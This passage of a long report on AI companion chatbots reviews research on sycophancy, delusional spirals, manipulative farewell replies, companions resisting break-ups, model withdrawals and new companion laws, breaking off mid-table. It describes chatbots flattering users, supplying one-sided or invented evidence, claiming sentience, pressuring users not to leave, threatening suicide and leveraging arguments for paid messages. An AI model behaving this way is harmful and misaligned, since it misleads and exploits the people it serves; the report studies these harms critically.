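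The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion that reflects her current belief, and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The team ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

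This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably above the impartial chatbot's. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinions and so didn't reinforce them.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, since the chatbot could still pick truths that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped a good deal. She learned to ignore a chatbot that flattered her most of the time, but one that flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies could still mislead her. Some risk remained even with both remedies in place. A sycophantic chatbot that told only truths misled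 the forewarned user more often than one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

Real users may be less careful than this ideal reasoner, but they can ask a friend or watch what the colleague does next, while she learns about the world only from the chatbot. The simulation is therefore a better model of someone who has stopped consulting anyone else than of the average user.

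### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how agreement affects real opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

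*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeing chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeing chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The researchers had expected a chatbot without special instructions to make opinions more extreme too, but it did not do so significantly.

These are small changes, and they followed a single conversation. Nobody has tested whether ten such conversations would move someone by 27 points or whether each effect would wear off before the next conversation.

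The third experiment separated validation from information. Some chatbots supported or challenged the participant with facts, and others did so without facts. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots used facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A designer might therefore be able to keep much of what people like about an agreeable companion while removing the one-sided facts that change their opinions.

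After talking to the agreeing version of the chatbot, participants were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered that version unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased. Someone in an echo chamber of one may therefore mistake the chatbot for an impartial adviser.

### Quarrels with other people

People mostly talk to companions about their own lives, and the effects of agreement look larger there. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community judged that the poster had behaved badly, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

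The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average difference in ratings between people who received endorsement and those who received disapproval.

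| Dispute | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined; warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined; reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own; live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

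The reply's tone made no significant difference to these judgements. This suggests that designers can make a companion sound warm without making users more self-righteous, and that a colder tone would not correct the harm of endorsing bad behaviour. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, perhaps because they already knew what had happened and how they felt about it. The experiments had no neutral group, so part of each difference may exist because disapproval made people humbler. In the political experiments, agreement and disagreement moved opinions by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the same is true of conflicts, endorsement accounts for only about half of each difference in the table.

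Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The effect in the title would make an echo chamber of one harder to leave, because someone who finds other people tiring will spend less time with anyone who might contradict him.

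### An experiment in which advice brought people together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophantic advice made people's choices less extreme. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some choices immediately and others after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot, either one designed to resemble ChatGPT or one instructed to be more supportive.

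The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% supporting arguments, had no detectable effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

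Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information. If 62% of its arguments supported someone's leaning, the other 38% did not, and some of those may have been new to that person. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and more facts, and people's answers became more accurate on problems with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, perhaps because experience had taught them to discount its support.

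Sycophancy still had an effect, since adding more of it cancelled the benefit. The experiment suggests that an ordinary chatbot's agreement carries more information than in the simplest Bayesian example. Its replies depend partly on the facts, even when they lean towards the user.

But a chatbot can supply facts about investments that a participant doesn't know, whereas its only information about the man's colleague is what the man has said, so it has little basis for correcting him. This may explain why agreement looks more harmful in quarrels, though the two studies also made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. The convergence was no weaker for moral decisions than for others, but the moral decisions concerned matters such as sharing money with a stranger, not whether the participant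 had wronged a friend.

### Delusional spirals

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone holds despite evidence against it. In a delusional spiral, a user becomes confident of something outlandish over long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, but he survived. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind.

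*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label each message. At least 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. It told one user that his insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

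In the logs, the user and chatbot also reinforced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may become romantic.

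The study cannot show how often chatbots lead to delusions, because participants volunteered through a survey or came through the Human Line Project's support group or journalists, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. It also has no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may flatter them almost as often without leading to delusions. The 70% includes messages that sum up what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, although the newer GPT-5 was also sycophantic with these users.

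The logs also can't show whether agreement caused the delusions, because someone who is becoming ill may seek out agreement and press a chatbot until he gets it. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, both suspected at some point that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. So a warning may not be enough once someone is deeply involved. These cases are the best evidence that an echo chamber of one can do severe harm, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the typical user.

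### Chatbots that change people's minds

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. This is far larger than the effects of agreement on political opinions, and it suggests that chatbots can do more than repeat a user's own views. But research on AI persuasion mostly uses chatbots instructed to change people's minds, and companions have no such instructions.

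Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters to test the effect of persuasion hidden in everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the margin of error on the percentage-point figure includes zero. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their opinion. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

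The covert version had few chances to argue, raising the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. Still, users whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. The effect also showed no sign of growing from week to week.

This is reassuring about one mechanism, the slow accumulation of passing remarks. However, the experiment tested opposing people's views, not reinforcing them, and reinforcement could have a stronger effect. The man brings up his colleague every evening, so a companion doesn't have to wait for an opening, and the subject fills the whole conversation, as it did in the open argument that moved people by 21 points. He is also less likely to notice a bias in his own favour. On the other hand, someone who already holds a belief has less room to move further towards it. To find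 out which matters more, researchers would have to follow people for months while a companion agreed or disagreed with something they cared about, and nobody has done this yet.

### Designs for disagreement

Pataranutaporn favours Socratic questions. In the podcast interview, he describes an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. One AI always gave them the correct answer, and another turned the same information into questions. People reached the right answer more often with the AI that asked questions.

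A companion could ask the man, "If he'd simply forgotten to copy you in, what would you expect him to do when you mention it?" This invites him to look for evidence that would distinguish a plot from an oversight, which agreement can't provide. But asking "What else has he done to undermine you?" would make matters worse. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions a chatbot asked was unrelated to how far people moved from their initial leaning. A question's effect probably depends more on what it draws attention to than on its form.

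Maes proposes that AI should show people another perspective on an issue. Her proposal fits the findings that endorsing replies rarely mention the other person and that choices converged more when a chatbot gave more opposing arguments. Neither finding shows that adding a perspective would be enough. The companion would also have to avoid inventing the colleague's motives. It could say that people often leave a name off an email by accident, but not that this colleague did.

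A companion could also practice calibrated disagreement, which means disagreeing as often and as firmly as the evidence warrants. Suppose it agrees with the man 90% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. If he starts out 60% confident, one agreement should raise his confidence to 82%, and one disagreement should lower it to 18%. The companion's agreement is informative because he knows it might have disagreed. A companion that always plays devil's advocate is as uninformative as one that always agrees, since it would object whether he was right or wrong.

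This is also a reason not to judge a design by how much it moderates people's opinions. Velez and colleagues' open chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so it moved supporters and opponents of the same policy in opposite directions. They cannot all have moved closer to the truth. If the man's colleague really is trying to get rid of him, a companion that talks him out of his suspicion harms him.

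In a private quarrel, a well-calibrated companion would often have to admit that it cannot tell who is right, because it has heard only one side. It could still be definite about parts of the story. If a user suspects a plot against him at work, for example, being left off two emails is weak evidence, while a forwarded message asking for his dismissal is strong evidence.

Developers could also keep the user's opinion from influencing the companion's assessment. In Batista and Griffiths' model, an unbiased chatbot ignores what the user believes when it chooses its evidence. A companion could approximate this by writing a neutral description of the events and having a fresh copy of the language model assess it before replying to the man. Nobody has tested this with companions, and his account of the events would still be one-sided with his opinion removed.

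None of these designs is likely to be enough for someone with an established delusion, which by definition resists contrary evidence. The companion should at least stop adding to the delusion and encourage the person to talk to a clinician or someone who knows them.

### Whether users would accept it

The main obstacle is that people prefer agreement. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. People may have reacted the same way in the number game, where 16.1% of those who received random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

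People do not seem to want unlimited agreement, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot's level of agreement may be close to what most people like best, which would give companies little reason to increase it. But users may not welcome less agreement either, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with an assistant that put accuracy first.

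Disagreement can change people's opinions even when they dislike it. Users rated Velez and colleagues' openly argumentative chatbot as far more biased than one that discussed autumn, but it still changed their opinions. A version that argued covertly changed opinions very little and left people less willing to keep using the assistant. A companion that disagrees should therefore do so openly, which also respects the user's right to decide what to make of the disagreement.

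The most acceptable design would probably validate feelings but not conclusions, because in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment validation accounted for people's enjoyment and one-sided facts accounted for the change in their opinions. The companion could tell the man that being left out is humiliating, then add that two missed emails don't show what his colleague intends. It could also offer to argue the colleague's side before he does anything hard to undo, such as resigning or filing a formal complaint. He could refuse, but he would at least know there was another side.

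## Ending a conversation, leaving a companion and losing one

Users can close the app if they dislike what a companion tells them, which is probably the strongest check they have on it. Many companion apps weaken this check by giving users a reason to stay when they say goodbye. Some companions also resist when a user tries to leave for good. When a company changes or withdraws a companion, people who wanted to keep it can lose it overnight.

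### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the window. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later" appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on which of three chatbots people used, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can send one more message before they do.

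To see how apps use that message, the researchers tested six popular ones. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them checked each reply for emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai.

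Flourish, the wellness app, had no such replies. The paper's main figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower that to 31%. De Freitas has financial ties to Flourish, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Still, the two readers agreed on nearly every reply, and the result shows that a companion app can let users leave.

The audit cannot show whether anyone designed these replies. A model could learn them by being rewarded for long conversations or by imitating how people talk. The most common tactic is to suggest that the user is leaving too soon, which a polite host might also do. Some replies counted as manipulative may therefore be fairly innocent, unlike "No, you're not going."

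### What a manipulative farewell does

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app that ended in one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

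The table combines results from the audit and both experiments. The first column of figures shows the percentage of manipulative replies in the audit that used each tactic. These percentages add up to more than 100% because a reply could use several tactics.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
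| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| A hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

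Every tactic tested kept people longer than a neutral goodbye, and the hook worked best. People who received it stayed because they were curious, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and 43% of people answered politely. When one companion said it feared being alone, the person reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

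An extra minute and a half does little harm by itself, but it could matter more to someone who tries to put the phone down at midnight and meets a new hook each time. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. Nobody has tested whether people learn to ignore such replies over months or whether guilt makes the replies more effective as a bond grows.

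The more forceful replies, neglectful or restraining, caused resentment and made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hook had no detectable effect on either intention, though people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that judged its farewells by complaints and cancellations would therefore remove the forceful replies and keep the hooks. Users who have heard "one more thing" every night for a month may be less forgiving than people who read a single exchange, but the company would see longer sessions before it saw any backlash.

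### Companions that resist a break-up

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Six of the relationships had ended.

One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later, the companion told her it had missed her. Another woman was dating a Character.AI character from a user's adaptation of a book, in which the character had a mental illness. It insulted her, told her not to wear a dress to a party, and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. She knew it wasn't real, but it frightened her enough that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

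Other companions made leaving harder long before their users tried to leave. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion started arguments and then blocked its user until she made up with it. Making up quickly used her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. The paywall fits this definition well. The suicide threat fits less clearly, because a model playing a possessive character may produce one without anyone at the company wanting it. Users need protection from both. A company can remove the paywall from arguments, but to prevent a threat that comes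 from a character's description, it needs a rule that overrides the character.

The study cannot show how common such resistance is. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share. Many users may leave without trouble and have no reason to post about it.

Leaving by choice seems easier than losing a companion. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities on how relationships with AI ended. People who ended the relationship themselves wrote about it more as something that was over and asked less often for help restoring it. One person had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, had come out to people they knew, and left to "truly live my life".

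The choice itself may not explain the difference, because people who choose to leave a companion may be more ready to leave. Leaving by choice can still hurt. A married man who deleted a fantasy role-play because it was taking over his thoughts wrote that he felt empty and broken.

### When the company changes or withdraws a companion

When a company replaces the model behind a companion, the companion can keep its name and memories but have a different manner. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study reasoned that an "AI family" moved to a new model would have the old memories but would not be the same beings.

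*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from 19 platforms of a company changing or ending companions that people were already using.

| What changed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion or service disappeared | 11 | Soulmate shut down |
| Access became more limited, or less history remained | 7 | Chai showed some users only their last 14 days of chat |
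| The company restricted what users could discuss | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to a different model |
| A new or updated model ran the companion | 4 | Character.AI introduced a model that users found repetitive |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role play |
| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |

Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, commercial or organisational problems in 11, and product development in five. One case had two reasons. In 20 cases the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while.

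The best-studied loss is Replika's removal of erotic role play in February 2023. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology.

De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika update with OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes their analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% in the Replika communities and 15% in the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health.

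Do and colleagues looked for similar effects in 19 of their 30 cases, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They used automatic classifiers to measure how much of the discussion showed signs of distress, then compared the two weeks after each change with the trend before it. They also allowed for changes in unrelated communities, such as one about films. On average, the odds that a post contained signs of anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds for suicidal language rose by 11.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If one post in 100 had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 1.1 in 100.

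The odds of suicidal language rose 46% more after changes that took away something users relied on for the relationship than after other changes. Restricting a topic could count as such a loss even though the companion remained available, so a change that engineers consider small may matter a great deal to users.

These studies measure what people write, not whether they have a clinical condition. Upset users may also post more than contented ones, so a community can appear more distressed even if no one's health has changed. Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, so their average is probably too high for ordinary updates. There is good evidence that some people grieve, but it doesn't show what share of all users do.

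### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users valued GPT-4o for its warmth and protested under the slogan #Keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protest combined grief with anger at having no choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study that separated the two. Posts that complained more strongly of being forced to switch were more likely to demand rights or fair treatment. Grief and attachment appeared in 13% to 17% of posts, regardless of how strongly people felt forced. The sample was small, but the findings suggest that letting users choose their model could reduce their sense of unfairness without removing the sadness of eventually losing one.

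Restoring GPT-4o gave people more time with it but may also have made the final withdrawal harder to accept. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who believed a loss could be reversed often kept trying to repair it. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into new chats, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again". Users had seen OpenAI reverse its decision once, so they had reason to hope it would do so again. If OpenAI had set a fixed retirement date when it first restored the model, users would have had a clearer idea of what to expect.

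### Character.AI in bankruptcy

As of early December 2026, Character.AI's consumer service is still running, but its future depends on a court. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it would close the platform unless it found a buyer willing to continue it. It told users they could export their data and said it intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features, but it did not promise a minimum notice period.

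On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with an offer of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the platform will continue under the new owner. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are resisting it. A Delaware court will consider the sale on 7–8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

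Users could therefore keep their companions but lose control over what they told them. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the assets for sale include users' private conversations. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of data and models until it knows whether the company had the right to collect and use the data. Even someone who left the app a year ago may have their conversations passed to a company they have never heard of.

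### What a company owes people who will miss its product

If a companion has helped people much, some of them will probably miss it when it ends. The better it comforts people, the more they lose, so a company can't prevent all grief without making its product worse. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient but also leaves them vulnerable to the company's actions.

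A company that sells a virtual partner has a duty of care because it invites the attachment, earns money from it and controls whether the companion continues. A retiring therapist doesn't owe patients a lifetime of appointments, but does owe them warning and help finding someone else, and the company has a similar obligation to its users. A company whose general assistant some people come to love owes them less because it promised less, but it still owes them something once it knows they exist.

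Such a duty concerns how a company makes a change, so it need not keep a harmful product in use. A company might still use it to claim that it cannot make a jealous companion less possessive because users would grieve, but grief alone is a poor reason to leave people with a product that harms them. Half of the changes that Do and colleagues collected had a safety or regulatory reason.

Many remedies for capture have the same problem, because making a companion less warm or less agreeable changes its personality for the people who already use it. A developer could introduce the change to new users first and tell existing users in advance what will be different. The developer should move faster if the old behaviour is dangerous. It can also move faster if the behaviour is new, since few people will have built a relationship around it, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew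 within days.

A bankrupt company may be unable to pay to shut down its companion carefully. Moxie, a companion robot for young children, lost its service when its maker's funding collapsed. The company gave notice and released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions. Other companies may not manage even that, so they would need to set aside money and prepare export tools while business is good.

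### Making it easy to leave

The best-supported proposal is for a companion to accept a goodbye at once. In the farewell experiments, people who received a neutral reply left sooner than those who received manipulative ones. The researchers did not measure whether the neutral reply improved anyone's sleep or wellbeing, but it respected what people had said they wanted.

A companion can accept a goodbye warmly, and cold replies hurt some people in the British trials of relationship-seeking AI. "Good night. Your train's at 7.40" is friendly and gives the user the useful fact immediately. "Before you go, there's something about tomorrow..." withholds the same fact to get another message. A simple rule would stop the companion from asking questions, raising new topics or claiming to need the user after a goodbye. The rule would need an exception for signs of danger, because "I just wanted to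 say goodbye to everyone" may be a suicide warning.

The rule should also cover notifications. Most of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched contained no recognisable farewell, and when people leave without saying goodbye, an app can still pressure them by messaging them later. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend's city when her AI companion sent messages asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

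Companions should never say they feel abandoned, whether the user is ending a chat or breaking up with them. The experiments support this for single chats, where a reply of this kind delayed people's exit and made them want to quit the app. Nobody has tested it for break-ups. A character in a drama may reasonably beg a lover to stay, so an app that offers fiction needs to recognise when the user is leaving the story itself. The companion should then drop the role and confirm how to delete the account or stop the messages.

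Chen and Hiniker also propose, but did not test, that a companion should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it. Matching would have stopped one companion from thanking its "human partner" in an essay before the woman using it had agreed to be its partner. But it does not protect a user who keeps raising the intensity. In the chat logs of delusional spirals, chatbots became far more likely to express romantic interest after users did. A safer companion would never raise the level of intimacy first and would sometimes stay below the user's.

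### Notice, export and planned endings

The evidence on advance notice is mixed. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, as summarised by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among the most attached. Across the Reddit cases, adequate notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, but signs of depression rose faster afterwards when companies had not given adequate notice. The analysis covered only 19 cases, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

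Advance notice of a shutdown does little for users who have no way to use the time. Soulmate's maker announced the app's closure about a week ahead but offered no practical help. Many users experienced the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companions elsewhere.

Practical help, such as exports, refunds, temporary access and farewell conversations, has stronger support in the Reddit data. When a company offered none, the odds that a post contained signs of loneliness rose 49% more than when it offered some. The range is wide, from 7% to 108%, and companies that offer help may also handle other parts of the change better. Do and colleagues grouped all these kinds of help together, so we cannot tell which of them works.

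Exporting conversations lets users keep a record and switch more easily to a rival, which reduces a company's hold over them. It also has risks, as in the case of the user who was using saved conversations to revive a companion that kept "dying". A company could offer a readable archive separately from a file for rebuilding the character, and explain that a different model will not behave the same way. Users should be able to choose either, and to delete the company's copy.

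A farewell period seems sensible because many people want to say goodbye, as participants did in the British trials. It should have a fixed end date, and the companion should stay unchanged until then. The companion should not use its last days to ask for promises or money. Nobody has tested a farewell period separately from other kinds of help.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose planning the ending from the start. Their prototype companion is a cloud, which people already expect to disappear. After the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship and reviews what the user has learned. In another version, the companion itself suggests the ending. Both versions are interface drawings that the researchers have not tested with users.

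A planned ending suits a companion with a limited purpose, such as helping someone practise conversations before starting university. It suits a housebound widow much less well, since she may still need company when the planned period ends. If the companion told her she was ready to move on, she could take it as rejection. It should tell her about any end date before she becomes attached, and let her extend it. Anyone who wants to leave early should be able to do so without a formal goodbye.

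Researchers could test planned endings by giving people the same companion for eight weeks and randomly varying whether they learn the end date at the start or only a few days before it. They would need to follow up with participants for months afterwards, because a design that produces a pleasant last conversation might still leave people lonelier.

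## Reminders, time limits and protection of minors

Even a companion that never discourages users from leaving relies on them to end the conversation. Lawmakers have therefore added external safeguards, such as a notice that the companion is software, a reminder after several hours, or a check of the user's age. These are easier to enforce than honesty or a suitable degree of warmth, because an inspector can see whether a notice appeared, but there is little evidence so far that they help.

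### How the deaths of young users led to new rules

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that it had offered children a dangerously designed product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to Setzer's death.

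Character.AI had already changed its service by then. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month, and it limited these chats to two hours a day in the meantime.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT many times. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes how his death drew attention to SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that state senators had introduced that January. Reports of internal Meta documents that showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children also drew attention to the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

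In September 2026 he signed a stricter one, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

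### What the law requires in December 2026

Rules in California, New York, China and the European Union already apply to AI companions. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Adam's Law keeps this definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general assistants too.

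New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service without such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full into Japanese.

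Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this duty but do not bind courts. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. The ban could apply to an extreme case of capture, but it sets no specific duties for companions.

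The table compares these rules with two laws that take effect in 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains the state's new Article 48, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces Adam's Law.

| Law and starting date | Notice about AI | Breaks and time | Crisis | Other design duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (November 2025) | Everyone: at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | None | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; refer to crisis services | None |
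| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Anyone who could be misled; all known minors | Known minors: break reminder every three hours | Refer to crisis services; publish the protocol | Known minors: measures against sexual content |
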